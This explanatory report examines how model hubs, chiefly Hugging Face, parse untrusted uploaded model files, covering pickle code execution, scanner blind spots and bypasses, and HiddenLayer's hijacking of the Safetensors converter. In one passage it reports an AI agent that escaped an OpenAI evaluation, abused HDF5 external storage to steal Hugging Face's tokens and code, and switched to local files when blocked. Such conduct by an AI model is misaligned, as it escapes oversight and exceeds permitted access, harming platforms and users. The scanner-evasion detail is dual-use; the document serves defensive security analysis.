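# Services that automatically parse untrusted uploaded model files

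## How an uploaded model file gets parsed, and what can go wrong

Developers store a trained machine-learning model in a model file, or checkpoint. Most of the file is weights, the numbers that training produced, and the rest is metadata or instructions for rebuilding the model. People share these files on public sites called model hubs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five hubs. Hugging Face, the largest of them, had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, and anyone with an account can upload another.

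To use a model file, a program first has to parse it, which means reading the bytes and building the model, or a description of it, in memory. An attacker can construct a file that makes the program crash, leak the contents of its memory, or run the attacker's code during this step. On a hub, parsing is often unattended, because scanners, converters, leaderboards and inference providers (companies that run models for their customers) open files all day in background processes. The process or container in which a service opens an uploaded file is called its parsing worker, and the damage a malicious file can do depends largely on what else that worker can access.

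A few formats are very common. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a major framework for building models, has long used it for weights. Safetensors is Hugging Face's replacement for pickle and consists of a text header and raw data, with no executable content, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. GGUF stores metadata, tensor descriptions and weights in one file (a tensor is an array of numbers, and a large model has hundreds). llama.cpp and Ollama, which run language models on ordinary computers, read GGUF files. HDF5 is a general format for scientific datasets. Keras, another framework, used it for complete models before moving to a ZIP archive with the extension `.keras`.

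### One file's route through a hub

When a user uploads a new language model, the first programs to open it are scanners. Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit (saved change), according to its *Malware Scanning* page. One scanner is the general antivirus program ClamAV. Another lists the functions that a pickle file would import by reading the file's instructions without running them, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page. Siddiq and colleagues also list TruffleHog, which looks for leaked passwords and keys, and commercial scanners from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog. If JFrog's scanner finds code inside the weights, it parses that code too, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog.

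The commit triggers all of this automatically. If a scanner finds a file unsafe, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. Regardless of its accuracy, each scanner is itself a parser that has to withstand hostile input.

The model page also shows facts such as the number of parameters. For a Safetensors file, software can get these without downloading the weights. As Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains, it fetches the first eight bytes, reads them as the header's length, then fetches that many more bytes and parses them as JSON, a plain-text data format. For GGUF files, the hub has a viewer that lists the metadata and each tensor's name, shape and precision, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF* page. Uploading a file or opening its page is enough to start this kind of parsing.

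Many model pages also have a widget, a box where a visitor can try the model in the browser. This involves much more than reading a header, because a machine has to load and run the whole model. In 2024 Hugging Face did this on its own Inference API. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that any user could upload a model and have the service run it, even a pickle file that the scanners had flagged as dangerous. According to Hugging Face's *Widgets* page, a widget now appears only when at least one outside inference provider hosts the model, and providers choose which models they deploy. An uploaded model therefore runs in a widget only after a provider has selected it, whether through an employee's decision or a rule about popularity.

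A developer's request for a model can cause Hugging Face's machines to open a pickle file without anyone choosing to open it there. Hugging Face runs a converter that turns pickle weights into Safetensors and offers the result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. A developer can request the Safetensors version of a model through transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. If that version doesn't exist, the library looks for an open pull request that contains it. If there isn't one, the library starts the converter, waits, and loads the new file from the resulting pull request. Hugging Face's commit message *Make using safetensors files automated* describes this sequence.

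The owner's consent also mattered little, because widgets will use the converted file even if the owner doesn't merge it, according to Hugging Face's automated pull request *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*. The security firm HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* how an attacker could take over the converter using the kind of model it was built to convert. Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert* page lists the converter as running.

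A second tool, gguf-my-repo, converts weights to GGUF and quantizes them, rewriting them at lower precision to save memory. One common setting stores each weight in 4.5 bits, where the original may have used 16 or 32. A user does request this conversion, but that user may also have made the file. A quantizer also has to process the tensors, so a malformed file has more chances to trigger a bug than it would in a program that reads only the header.

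Evaluating a model also requires loading it, so whoever produces the test scores for a leaderboard has to load the models it ranks. Since February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, users have been able to submit results from tests they ran themselves, so the submitter loads the model. Other leaderboards and competitions run the submitted models themselves. Some of these forbid models that come with their own code, and Siddiq and colleagues found developers complaining about this rule.

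The last stage is serving, when a customer uploads a model to a cloud platform and the platform's software loads it to answer requests. A research group might instead write a script that downloads a checkpoint by name and loads it on a shared cluster. In both cases someone made a decision, but it was usually about which model to use, and very few people look inside the file.

### Four ways for a file to do harm

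A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out in order. Some of these import a Python function by name, and another calls the function with arguments from the file. In a harmless demonstration from Hugging Face, loading a file that should contain only one line of text prints a taunt and then returns the text as normal. A malicious author could replace the taunt with harmful code. Pickle's designers meant it to work like this, so there is no bug to patch. PyTorch has a restricted loader that accepts only tensors and simple values, but plenty of software still uses the unrestricted one. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls pickle "still a pervasive security issue" and counts the companies that host models, along with their users, among those at risk.

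Model files that don't use pickle can also run code when loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws that allowed this in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving models from the scikit-learn framework. Both tools describe a model in JSON and promise safer loading. Google's security team, which handled some of the reports, told the researchers that "models are code". In one of the flaws (CVE-2025-1550 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), the JSON could name a Python function from outside Keras as if it were a layer of the model, and Keras would call it even in "safe mode". Keras 3.9 limited the names to trusted modules, but the researchers then got round the limit with functions from inside Keras.

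Other repositories ship code openly, as Python files next to the weights. A new architecture may need code that the standard library lacks, and without those files every user would have to rewrite it. The repository for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, contains a Python configuration file. If a user loads the model with the option `trust_remote_code`, the transformers library downloads that file and runs it with the user's privileges. Loading a stranger's altered copy with the same option runs the stranger's code. Siddiq and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories. That is only 1.74 percent of the total, but the number created each month rose from a few dozen in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. When the team reviewed the five hubs' defences in October 2025, none had comprehensive sandboxing for this code.

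Some formats can make a parser access other files without running any code. HDF5's external storage feature lets a dataset keep its raw data in a separate file on disk, which the reader opens and returns as data. This is useful for laboratories with very large recordings, but dangerous on a server that parses untrusted uploads. In July 2026, an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation used the feature against Hugging Face. According to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a worker read a dataset file and returned its own secrets, access tokens and source code to the agent. A related trick is the "archive slip", in which an entry in a ZIP-like archive has a path that leads outside the intended unpacking folder. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* includes it among model-file threats.

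The remaining danger is that a parser uses numbers from the file without checking them. The first eight bytes of a Safetensors file give the length of its header, and they can express a length of up to 18 billion gigabytes. A program that reserved that much memory would crash, so the Safetensors library refuses any header above 100 MB. The header gives each tensor's type and shape and the positions where its data begins and ends. In the file for GPT-2, an early language model, one tensor consists of 768 four-byte numbers, and its two positions are 3,072 bytes apart, as they should be. In a hostile file, the distance between the positions may not match the type and shape, so the parser has to check that it does.

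GGUF has the same weakness in a different place. Its header gives the number of tensor records that follow, as the layout on the documentation site Mintlify shows. If the header lists a thousand records but the file has only ten, a carelessly written parser in C or C++, the languages of the framework that GGUF serves, can read past the end of the data and pick up whatever else the process had in memory, perhaps another user's prompt or a password. This is an out-of-bounds read, as was Ollama's memory leak. A bug that lets the file control what the program writes to memory is worse, because it can lead to code execution.

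### Where the worker runs

Services usually run their workers in containers. A container is a packaged process with its own view of the system, but it shares the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system) with the other containers there. Kubernetes, the most common software for running containers across many machines, runs them in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network. In a container escape, a flaw lets code inside a container reach the host. The attacker may then gain access to every tenant (a customer who shares the service's machines with others) with work on that machine.

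Cloud machines need their own credentials, for instance to fetch data from storage. They get these from a metadata service, an address inside the cloud that returns a machine's identity and keys on request. Unless an administrator blocks the route, a container on that machine can often request them too. Egress is any outbound connection from a worker. An attacker running code on a worker generally needs egress to send out stolen data or receive further commands.

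To attack someone's laptop, an attacker must first get that person to load the malicious model. Digregorio and colleagues studied this case, and their attacker has to plant the file somewhere reputable or send it to the victim directly. Siddiq and colleagues describe similar work for attackers who use remote code: passing off an altered copy as an improvement, hijacking a trusted account, or tampering with the download. Attackers targeting a service can skip these steps because the service opens the file they upload. Wiz's researchers kept their malicious model private, so no other user could find it and raise an alarm. The attacker can also try again as often as the service allows, which helps a great deal with memory bugs that return different data each time.

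Compromising a laptop exposes one person's files and passwords, but compromising a parsing worker may expose the service's own. Wiz's researchers could reach the underlying machine's metadata service from the pod that ran their model. They took on that machine's identity within the cluster and could read secrets, which in a shared system may give access to other customers' models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after the July intrusion, describes the data-processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

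A service does have one large advantage. It can give each file a disposable machine with no credentials and no network, which hardly any laptop owner would bother to do. How much harm a bad file does therefore depends on details that differ from one service to the next, and five questions bring them out:

1. **What opened the file?** A scanner that only lists a pickle's imports runs much less risk than a converter that loads it. The answer also shows whether a person chose to open the file or an upload was enough.
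2. **What ran?** The attacker's code may have run, or the parser may only have crashed or returned data it shouldn't have. The HDF5 trick ran no attacker code and still produced access tokens.
3. **Which credentials were in reach?** These include passwords and tokens in the worker's settings as well as anything the metadata service would hand over.
4. **Where could the worker connect?** In the July 2026 attack, Elastic notes, a list of permitted web addresses stopped the agent's early attempts to reach the cloud metadata service. The agent turned to local files instead, and restrictions on web addresses do nothing about those.
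5. **What did the worker share with other tenants?** The kernel is the obvious candidate, but storage, networks and internal services count as well. When Wiz tested Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting for small applications, the running containers were well isolated. The step that built them was not: it had access to a common store of container images, where one customer could overwrite another's.

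## Hugging Face's upload scanners

Several scanners open each new file on Hugging Face, and they look for different threats. ClamAV finds many dangerous files but doesn't cover pickle exploits, according to Hugging Face, so the open-source tool PickleScan checks pickles separately. TruffleHog searches for leaked keys, which mainly protects the uploader. One of the two commercial scanners, Protect AI's Guardian, covers pickle, Keras and other exploits. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), an evaluation of scanners, also lists VirusTotal, which passes a file to dozens of antivirus engines.

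Scan results arrive at different times. Hugging Face allows up to a few minutes for the malware scan. JFrog's own scanning product checks public models every few hours, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. A service that fetches a model right after upload may therefore load it before all the results are available.

### Reading a pickle without running it

In Hugging Face's harmless demonstration, the pickle file imports `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code. The file's instructions put `exec` and a line of text on a stack, a pile of values they can add to or take from. The REDUCE instruction then takes both off and calls `exec` with the text.

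A scanner can find that import with `pickletools`, a module in Python's standard library that decodes the instructions without executing them. PickleScan checks each imported function's name against a list of safe functions and a list of dangerous ones. It marks an import as dangerous if the name is on the dangerous list, and as suspicious if the name is on neither. The hub displays the imports next to the file and highlights the ones that look bad.

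This method is limited because a function's name doesn't show what the file will do with it. Python's `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, appears both in attacks and in ordinary files for YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Hugging Face maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, doesn't audit Python packages for safety, and tells users that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

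### A bad verdict is a label

When a scanner flags a file, Hugging Face shows a warning but doesn't block the file. The file stays available until its owner removes it, so the Inference API could still run flagged models in 2024.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the labels on recent popular models. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had a valid scan result for 8,859 of these files, and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. The most popular model with an "unsafe" file had about 600,000 downloads a month, so the label doesn't stop people from using a model.

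The other 685 pickle-based files had no valid result. A missing badge on Hugging Face can mean that the scan is running, is waiting to run, or has failed, and a visitor can't tell which. The researchers found no malicious behaviour in these files either.

Scan labels are meant for people who visit the model page, who will probably notice a warning. A converter or evaluation script that downloads a file by name doesn't load that page, so its programmers would have to make it check the scan result and decide what it should do when there isn't one.

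### What other hubs check

Hugging Face does far more than its competitors. Siddiq and colleagues compared the documented upload checks of five hubs as of October 2025:

| Hub | Check on upload | Automated malware scan | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automated scan of every push | Yes, several scanners | File badges and page warnings |
| OpenCSG | None; open uploads | None documented | None documented |
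| ModelScope | None documented | None | Only after download, for models with remote code |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review each contribution | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | None | None documented | Prompt before running a repository's code |

OpenMMLab's human review is the strictest check in the table, but the hub had only 16 repositories.

Pradhan and colleagues disagree with the table about OpenCSG, which they report uses a closed-source scanner called Gentel. But when they uploaded malicious test models there, Gentel didn't scan the repository. They also uploaded models to ModelScope and GitHub, which have no scanner for model files, and neither site flagged them.

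### How well the scanners work

Three evaluations from 2026 give very different impressions of the same tools, partly because they asked different questions.

For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan and colleagues designed three new kinds of malicious pickle and put each into 1,000 popular text-generation models. They ran five open-source tools on the resulting 3,000 files and on 3,000 benign models. PickleScan and Protect AI's ModelScan look for dangerous imports, while Trail of Bits' Fickling allows only imports on an approved list. The other two tools were PyTorch's restricted loader and ModelTracer, which loads the model and records its system calls.

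Qin and colleagues collected 959 benign files and 92 malicious ones, and compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO. The table combines the two sets of results. Each tool's percentages of missed and flagged files exclude files it could not scan.

| Tool | Pradhan: malicious files caught (of 3,000) | Pradhan: benign files flagged (of 3,000) | Qin: files scanned | Qin: malicious files missed | Qin: benign files flagged |
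|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 | – | – | – |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 | – | – | – |
| DITTO | – | – | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan detected none of the malicious files in one study and every malicious file in the other. The most likely explanation is that the two teams treated its "suspicious" verdict differently. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded sample files to Hugging Face, the hub's version of PickleScan marked two of the three kinds as suspicious, although the open-source version had scored zero on both. The studies also used different benign files. Pradhan's team used only models that Hugging Face's scanners hadn't flagged, so PickleScan was unlikely to raise false alarms on them.

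On the live hub, the four other scanners (JFrog's, Protect AI's, ClamAV and VirusTotal) flagged none of the three kinds. The third kind passed all five scanners, but it works only if the victim first installs a package that the attacker supplies. An unattended converter that downloads just the weights wouldn't have the package, so the file couldn't run its code there. A service that automatically installs the software a repository lists as required would be exposed. Pradhan and colleagues found such lists in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

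Scanners catch older attacks much more often. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 samples from MalHug, a collection of malicious models found on Hugging Face. Scanners are therefore useful against attackers who reuse known methods, and such attackers seem to be common. They offer little protection against someone who tests a file against the scanners before uploading it, which anyone can do with the open-source ones.

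PickleScan's perfect detection rate in the *DITTO* study also needs correcting, because the miss rate leaves out unscanned files. Seven of the malicious files came from earlier research on packaging that scanners can't handle. None of the three existing scanners could scan them, so they weren't counted as misses.

DITTO avoids this by letting the machine-learning framework find the pickle data as it normally would, then intercepting that data before anything runs. It simulates the instructions, recording imports and calls without executing them. It then discards routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. This takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with 0.25 seconds or less for the others.

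DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. It missed 24 malicious files when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in one preliminary test, which is too little evidence to rely on.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) examined how often scanners reach a verdict. The team, from eBay, built 170 synthetic files and grouped copies and variants into 145 families, of which 70 were malicious, 65 benign and 10 malformed. F1, the usual score for detectors, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious files that the tool catches. ModelScan had a perfect F1 score, but it reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 malicious and benign families (49.6 percent). Of the other 68, 48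 were malicious.

A second scanner was of limited help because the tools that caught what another missed also flagged nearly all the benign files. Fickling and another tool, ModelAudit, both flagged all 48 of those malicious families, but ModelAudit also flagged 60 of the 65 benign families, and Fickling flagged all 50 of the benign families on which it gave a verdict. The percentages don't carry over to Hugging Face, because the files were synthetic and PickleScan wasn't among the tools tested. The number of unfinished scans is still relevant to any service that treats "no alarm" as "safe".

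### Three reasons for missed files

Security researchers reported several flaws in PickleScan during 2025. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four, all fixed by version 0.0.23. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. JFrog reported them on 29 June, and the maintainer released a fix on 2 September. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but the maintainer confirmed the flaws by fixing them. Most of the seven flaws fall into one of three classes, as do the failures of other scanners.

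A scanner can miss a malicious file because it never opens it. PickleScan used file extensions to decide what to examine, so it could overlook a pickle inside a model archive that PyTorch would still load (CVE-2025-1889). Large files might also go unscanned. In a forum thread titled *ClamAV - Scanning Files Larger than 2GB*, a user wrote that ClamAV can't scan files over 2 GB and asked how Hugging Face managed it. This is one user's account, and Hugging Face may well have a workaround, but many current models are far larger than 2 GB.

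Python files that come with a model are a larger gap in scanning. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on repositories with custom loading code. The tools reported nothing in that code, because they are mainly built to inspect saved model files. This code therefore gets much less scrutiny than pickles do, although attackers need no special technique to make it run.

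A scanner that relies on a blocklist can miss a dangerous function that isn't on the list. Python has a huge number of libraries, and many contain a function that can run a command. Trail of Bits argues that a complete list of dangerous imports is impossible in practice, and vulnerabilities since found in PickleScan support this. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a way to hide a dangerous call from PickleScan versions before 1.0.1. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* covers another gap in the blocklist, in versions before 1.0.4.

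The alternative is a list of approved imports, as in Fickling, but with its default list, Fickling flagged at least 94 percent of benign models in both studies (see the table above). JFrog prefers a well-maintained blocklist and warns that strict approved lists encourage developers to switch off the check.

A scan is reliable only if the scanner interprets a file exactly as PyTorch will. Several of the 2025 flaws involved archives with small inconsistencies that made PickleScan stop with an error, while PyTorch ignored them and loaded the model.

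The same mismatch appeared in two malicious models that the security firm ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, the news site CyberScoop reported. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous content. Python's loader, by contrast, executes instructions as it reads them, so a file that is broken near the end can run malicious code before the loader reaches the broken part. The models were removed quickly after ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January 2025. In August, GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) recorded a parsing flaw that affected PickleScan, ModelScan and the scanners running on Hugging Face.

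Fixing each mismatch between the scanner and PyTorch as it turns up is slow. PyTorch supports several packaging formats and changes over time, and the scanner's developers have to copy its behaviour, including its tolerance for broken files. DITTO's approach of using the framework's own loader is more robust here, but it exposes that loader to every hostile file.

### Files that aim at memory bugs

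All of this concerns files that run code by design. A malformed GGUF or ONNX file (ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks) may contain no code or function names, only a number that doesn't fit the rest of the file, so searching for suspicious imports can't find the problem.

JFrog's documentation lists GGUF and HDF5 among the formats JFrog scans, but not ONNX. It describes scanning for models that execute malicious code while loading, and doesn't mention memory corruption. An HDF5 file that points to other files on the server doesn't clearly fit that description either, since reading those files requires no code in the upload.

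The three evaluations don't settle the matter. Two tested only pickle-based files, and Lan and colleagues excluded GGUF, ONNX and Safetensors. The closest evidence is their test of ten families of malformed pickle files. No scanner gave a security verdict on any of them, because ModelScan didn't finish its analysis and the other two finished without a finding that counted as one. The files were truncated and were not working exploits, so the results are weak evidence about detection, but they suggest that the tools aren't designed to treat a broken structure as a threat.

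A scanner could do better by validating the format, checking counts, positions and sizes as a careful parser does. This would stop many crude attacks, but not a valid file that triggers a bug in one particular program. An antivirus signature could also catch copies of a known exploit file once someone has reported it. Until someone tests whether the scanners catch such files, a clean badge on a GGUF file is best not treated as evidence that the file won't trigger a memory bug.

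### The scanner as a target

ClamAV has to unpack many file types to look inside them, and several of its unpackers have had memory bugs. Attackers can reach all of these unpackers through a model hub. Since Hugging Face scans every file in a repository, an attacker can upload a PDF or a Windows program instead of a model.

Researchers found a number of such bugs in 2025 and 2026:

- **PDF files:** According to Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting clamav package* (2025), a crafted PDF could crash ClamAV or make it execute the attacker's code (CVE-2025-20260).
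- **Packed Windows programs:** In its July 2026 release notes, ClamAV (2026) reported a crash in one unpacker that affected versions as far back as 2005. Another bug let a malformed program write beyond its memory buffer.
- **ZIP archives:** The notes for August 2026 from ClamAV (2026) describe a write beyond the end of a buffer while indexing an archive (CVE-2026-20337). It affected versions 1.5.0 to 1.5.3.

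The ZIP bug is the most relevant, because current PyTorch checkpoints and `.keras` files are ZIP archives. The official description in *CVE-2026-20337* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a crash as the only consequence. A crash can still help an attacker by interrupting scanning for other users, and it may leave the hostile file without a badge, like a file not yet scanned.

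PickleScan has a smaller attack surface. It is written in Python, which does its own memory checks, so a malformed file is more likely to stop the scan than to take over the process. ModelTracer caught 89 percent of the *ShadowPickle* files with no false alarms, but it has to load each model, which gives any malicious code a chance to run. Qin and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason. A service that uses this kind of detection needs to isolate the scanner at least as well as it would a converter.

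Little is public about where Hugging Face's scanners run. Cisco announced that its Foundation AI team would provide the platform and scan every public file on the hub with an updated ClamAV engine, so a file that exploited a flaw in ClamAV might compromise a Cisco machine. Hugging Face promises in its documentation that every file in a user's repositories will be scanned, but Cisco's announcement mentions only public files, so it is unclear who scans the private ones.

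Hugging Face's pages on malware and pickle scanning describe what the scanners look for. They don't give the ClamAV version, the credentials on the scanning machine, its network access or what it shares with other systems. The scanners may be very well isolated, but outsiders can't check. The sources here record no case of an attacker breaking into the hub through a scanner.

### Why Hugging Face doesn't block

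The companies involved don't claim that scanning is enough. JFrog recommends several layers of defense, including a sandbox and a move to safer formats such as Safetensors. Sonatype advises loading pickles only in controlled environments with restricted permissions. On this view, a scanner that misses some files is still useful because it stops simple attacks and leaves fewer for the other layers to stop.

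The main argument against automatic blocking is that it would mostly block legitimate models. Hugging Face points out that code inside model weights isn't always malicious. In Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, blocking every file labelled "caution" or "unsafe" would have removed 3,019 of the 8,859 scanned files, about a third. Blocking only the "unsafe" files would have removed 21, all harmless. Restricted loaders also reject legitimate models. Even PickleBall, which adapts its list of permitted functions to each library, rejected 51 of 252 benign models.

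Popular repositories are not a representative sample, because malware is more likely to be in obscure accounts with few downloads. Blocking files there would do more good and annoy fewer people. Scanners also give conflicting results. JFrog notes that Hugging Face marks some models as dangerous that JFrog's scanner clears, and vice versa, so whether a model was blocked would depend on which scanner's result was used.

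Labelling seems defensible for a hub that exists to share files, but much less so for a service that loads them on its own machines. JFrog advises organisations to remove a model whenever its scan fails for any reason, and a converter or leaderboard could adopt that rule with little downside. It would reject some good models, but their owners could resubmit them as Safetensors.

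## Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service in 2024

In 2024 a visitor could start Hugging Face's Safetensors converter without the repository owner's permission by typing the repository's name into the converter's web page, which ran as a Space. An account called SFconvertbot then opened a pull request. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) note that anyone could request a conversion of any public repository, so owners received pull requests that strangers had triggered. To convert a private repository, a user pasted in their own access token.

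Hugging Face presented the service as a way to take risk off users' computers. An early version of its *What is safetensors?* page said that anything bad in a file would be the hub's problem instead of the user's, and added, "we're equipped with dealing with it."

### Why the converter had to open the pickle

The pickle instructions in a PyTorch checkpoint describe how to assemble the tensors from the raw data, so a converter has to interpret those instructions before it can write the new file. The security firm Checkmarx makes the same point about importing from any older format. The converted file is safer for later users, but the conversion itself carries the risk of opening the original.

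A converter can interpret a pickle without carrying out every instruction in it. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch introduced its restricted loader in version 1.13, in November 2022. Hugging Face's conversion script used the unrestricted loader.

Reviewers from Trail of Bits noticed this risk almost a year before HiddenLayer's attack. Two consultants spent a week in March 2023 reviewing the Safetensors library, whose repository also contained the conversion script. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) warned that an attacker could upload a malicious PyTorch model and run code on the hub when the script converted it. They rated the severity "undetermined" because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the hub, or what protected the system if it did. They recommended adding a warning in the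 short term and, in the long term, either switching to restricted loading or removing the script.

Hugging Face added a warning with a confirmation prompt, and in April 2023 the reviewers marked the finding as resolved. But the prompt appears only when someone runs the script from a command line. The web service skips it by calling the conversion function directly. In the current script, the prompt also includes advice to use the hosted converter or a similar service for files the user doesn't trust. This is reasonable advice for an individual, but it steers the least trusted files towards Hugging Face's own service.

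EleutherAI, a research group that had helped to commission the review, announced the results in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The announcement says the reviewers found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair description of the library, but the announcement omits the finding that the conversion script could run an attacker's code.

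### HiddenLayer's attack, step by step

HiddenLayer published its attack in February 2024 under the title "Silent Sabotage". The researchers carried out some steps on the live service, tried others on their own systems, and inferred the rest.

The researchers first tested a local copy of the converter with a model containing a harmless instruction to print a word. The word appeared, which confirmed that loading the model ran their code. The conversion then failed, because the converter stops if the old and new files differ in size by more than 1 percent. Their code was already running inside the converter, so they had it disable the check. When they submitted the modified model to the live service, the service converted it and opened a pull request.

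The converter needs a network connection to download models and create pull requests. HiddenLayer tested whether the converter could also connect to servers outside Hugging Face, and received a web request from the live service at an address the researchers controlled. The request showed that their code ran on Hugging Face's system and that the system allowed outbound connections to outside servers. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) described hijacking the hosted service as "hypothetically possible", which understates what the researchers had done.

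The researchers did not take the bot's token, but they had good grounds to infer that it could be stolen. They had already run code in the converter's process and sent a request out, and the public source code showed that the converter read the token from its environment settings, where any code in the same process could also read it. With the token, an attacker could have opened pull requests on any repository in the name of an official bot, offering a backdoored model as a security update. The owner would normally have had to merge the change, although the transformers library could also load a Safetensors file from an open pull request.

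The evidence that an attacker's changes would persist is weaker. HiddenLayer built its own Space with Gradio, the web toolkit that the converter used, and designed it to run whatever code a user entered. The researchers replaced one of the Space's functions, refreshed the page, and found the replacement still in use. They concluded that an attacker could have altered the real converter so that it tampered with models other people submitted later. This is plausible because the two applications were built similarly. However, the test didn't include a second user or show how long a change would have lasted before the real Space restarted.

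HiddenLayer also inferred that an altered converter could steal the tokens people entered for private repositories. Its accompanying press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), goes further and warns that any such user "is liable to have had their token stolen". The company gave no evidence that anyone had stolen one. The converter's form asks for a read-only token, so a thief could have copied the private models and datasets of a user who supplied one, but not changed them.

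The container may have protected the host, but none of this required escaping it, because Hugging Face had put the token inside. HiddenLayer thought most of the risk fell on the hub's users and their repositories, since Spaces exist to run code from the public and Hugging Face had isolated them accordingly.

### What the reach figures measure

HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot and called them pull requests in its press release. They probably were, since Casey and colleagues later collected 43,596 pull-request addresses from the bot's activity page. HiddenLayer also examined the ten most downloaded models from each of Google and Microsoft. Those that had merged the bot's changes had 16,342,855 downloads in total in the previous month. One Google image model had 3,836,972 monthly downloads, and the only pull request its owners had accepted was the bot's.

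These numbers indicate how many people an attack might have affected, and include no confirmed victims. HiddenLayer found no sign of compromise in the Google model. Download counts can also overstate the number of people exposed, since one automated system can download the same model many times and some users may have loaded the original pickle instead of the converted file. The 905 models mentioned in the press release are all the models that Google and Microsoft hosted on the hub, and only some of them had merged a conversion.

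HiddenLayer wrote that owners widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute, but Casey and colleagues found that most developers ignored its pull requests. A forged pull request would therefore have failed in most repositories, although one merged by a company like Google could have affected millions of downloads.

Conversion is supposed to leave a model's weights unchanged, so owners who merged a conversion can check it for a backdoor if they still have a trusted copy of the original. They can use a program to compare the two files tensor by tensor, and any difference would need an explanation.

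### How conversion runs in 2026

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give the company time to shut the service down or add safeguards. The Hacker News' article includes no reply from Hugging Face. A copy of the converter that a user had stored on Hugging Face by June 2024 uses restricted loading, so the company had probably added restricted loading to the converter by then.

The service is still running, and a staff member updated its conversion script around January 2026, according to Hugging Face's *convert* page. Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the service as the easiest way to convert a model. The published script now uses the restricted loader. It also reloads each new file and checks that every tensor matches the original.

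The design around the loader has changed much less. The web application's code, which Hugging Face also publishes, still reads the bot's token into the process that opens the uploaded file. The application converts one model at a time and queues up to ten requests. The script creates a temporary folder for each job and then deletes it, but the same process handles the next job. Hugging Face may have added protections outside this code, such as limits on network access.

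Tokens stored in Spaces are also exposed to attacks unrelated to model files. Later in 2024, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into the Spaces platform that may have exposed some Spaces' secrets, according to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. The company revoked the affected tokens. SecurityWeek did not link the intrusion to the converter.

### Which change would have stopped which step

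Three changes could each have interrupted the attack described by HiddenLayer, at different points:

| Step | Restricted loading | Bot's token in a separate process | Fresh container for each job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file runs code in the converter | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| The code contacts an outside server | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| The code steals the bot's token | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
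| The code tampers with later conversions | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| The code steals later users' tokens | Stops it | Only if that process holds their tokens too | Stops it |

Restricted loading is the best single change because every later step depends on running code. Its main drawback is that it rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories whose only model files were pickles, and found that 219 (15.4 percent) contained at least one model the restricted loader couldn't open. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. This drawback seems acceptable for a converter, since owners can convert rejected models on their own machines. PyTorch accepted it when it made restricted loading the default from version 2.6, according to its *BC-Breaking Change*.

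If restricted loading is the only protection, one flaw in the loader exposes everything else again. The loader also missed some malicious files in Pradhan and colleagues' tests, although this doesn't show that those files could have run code in this converter.

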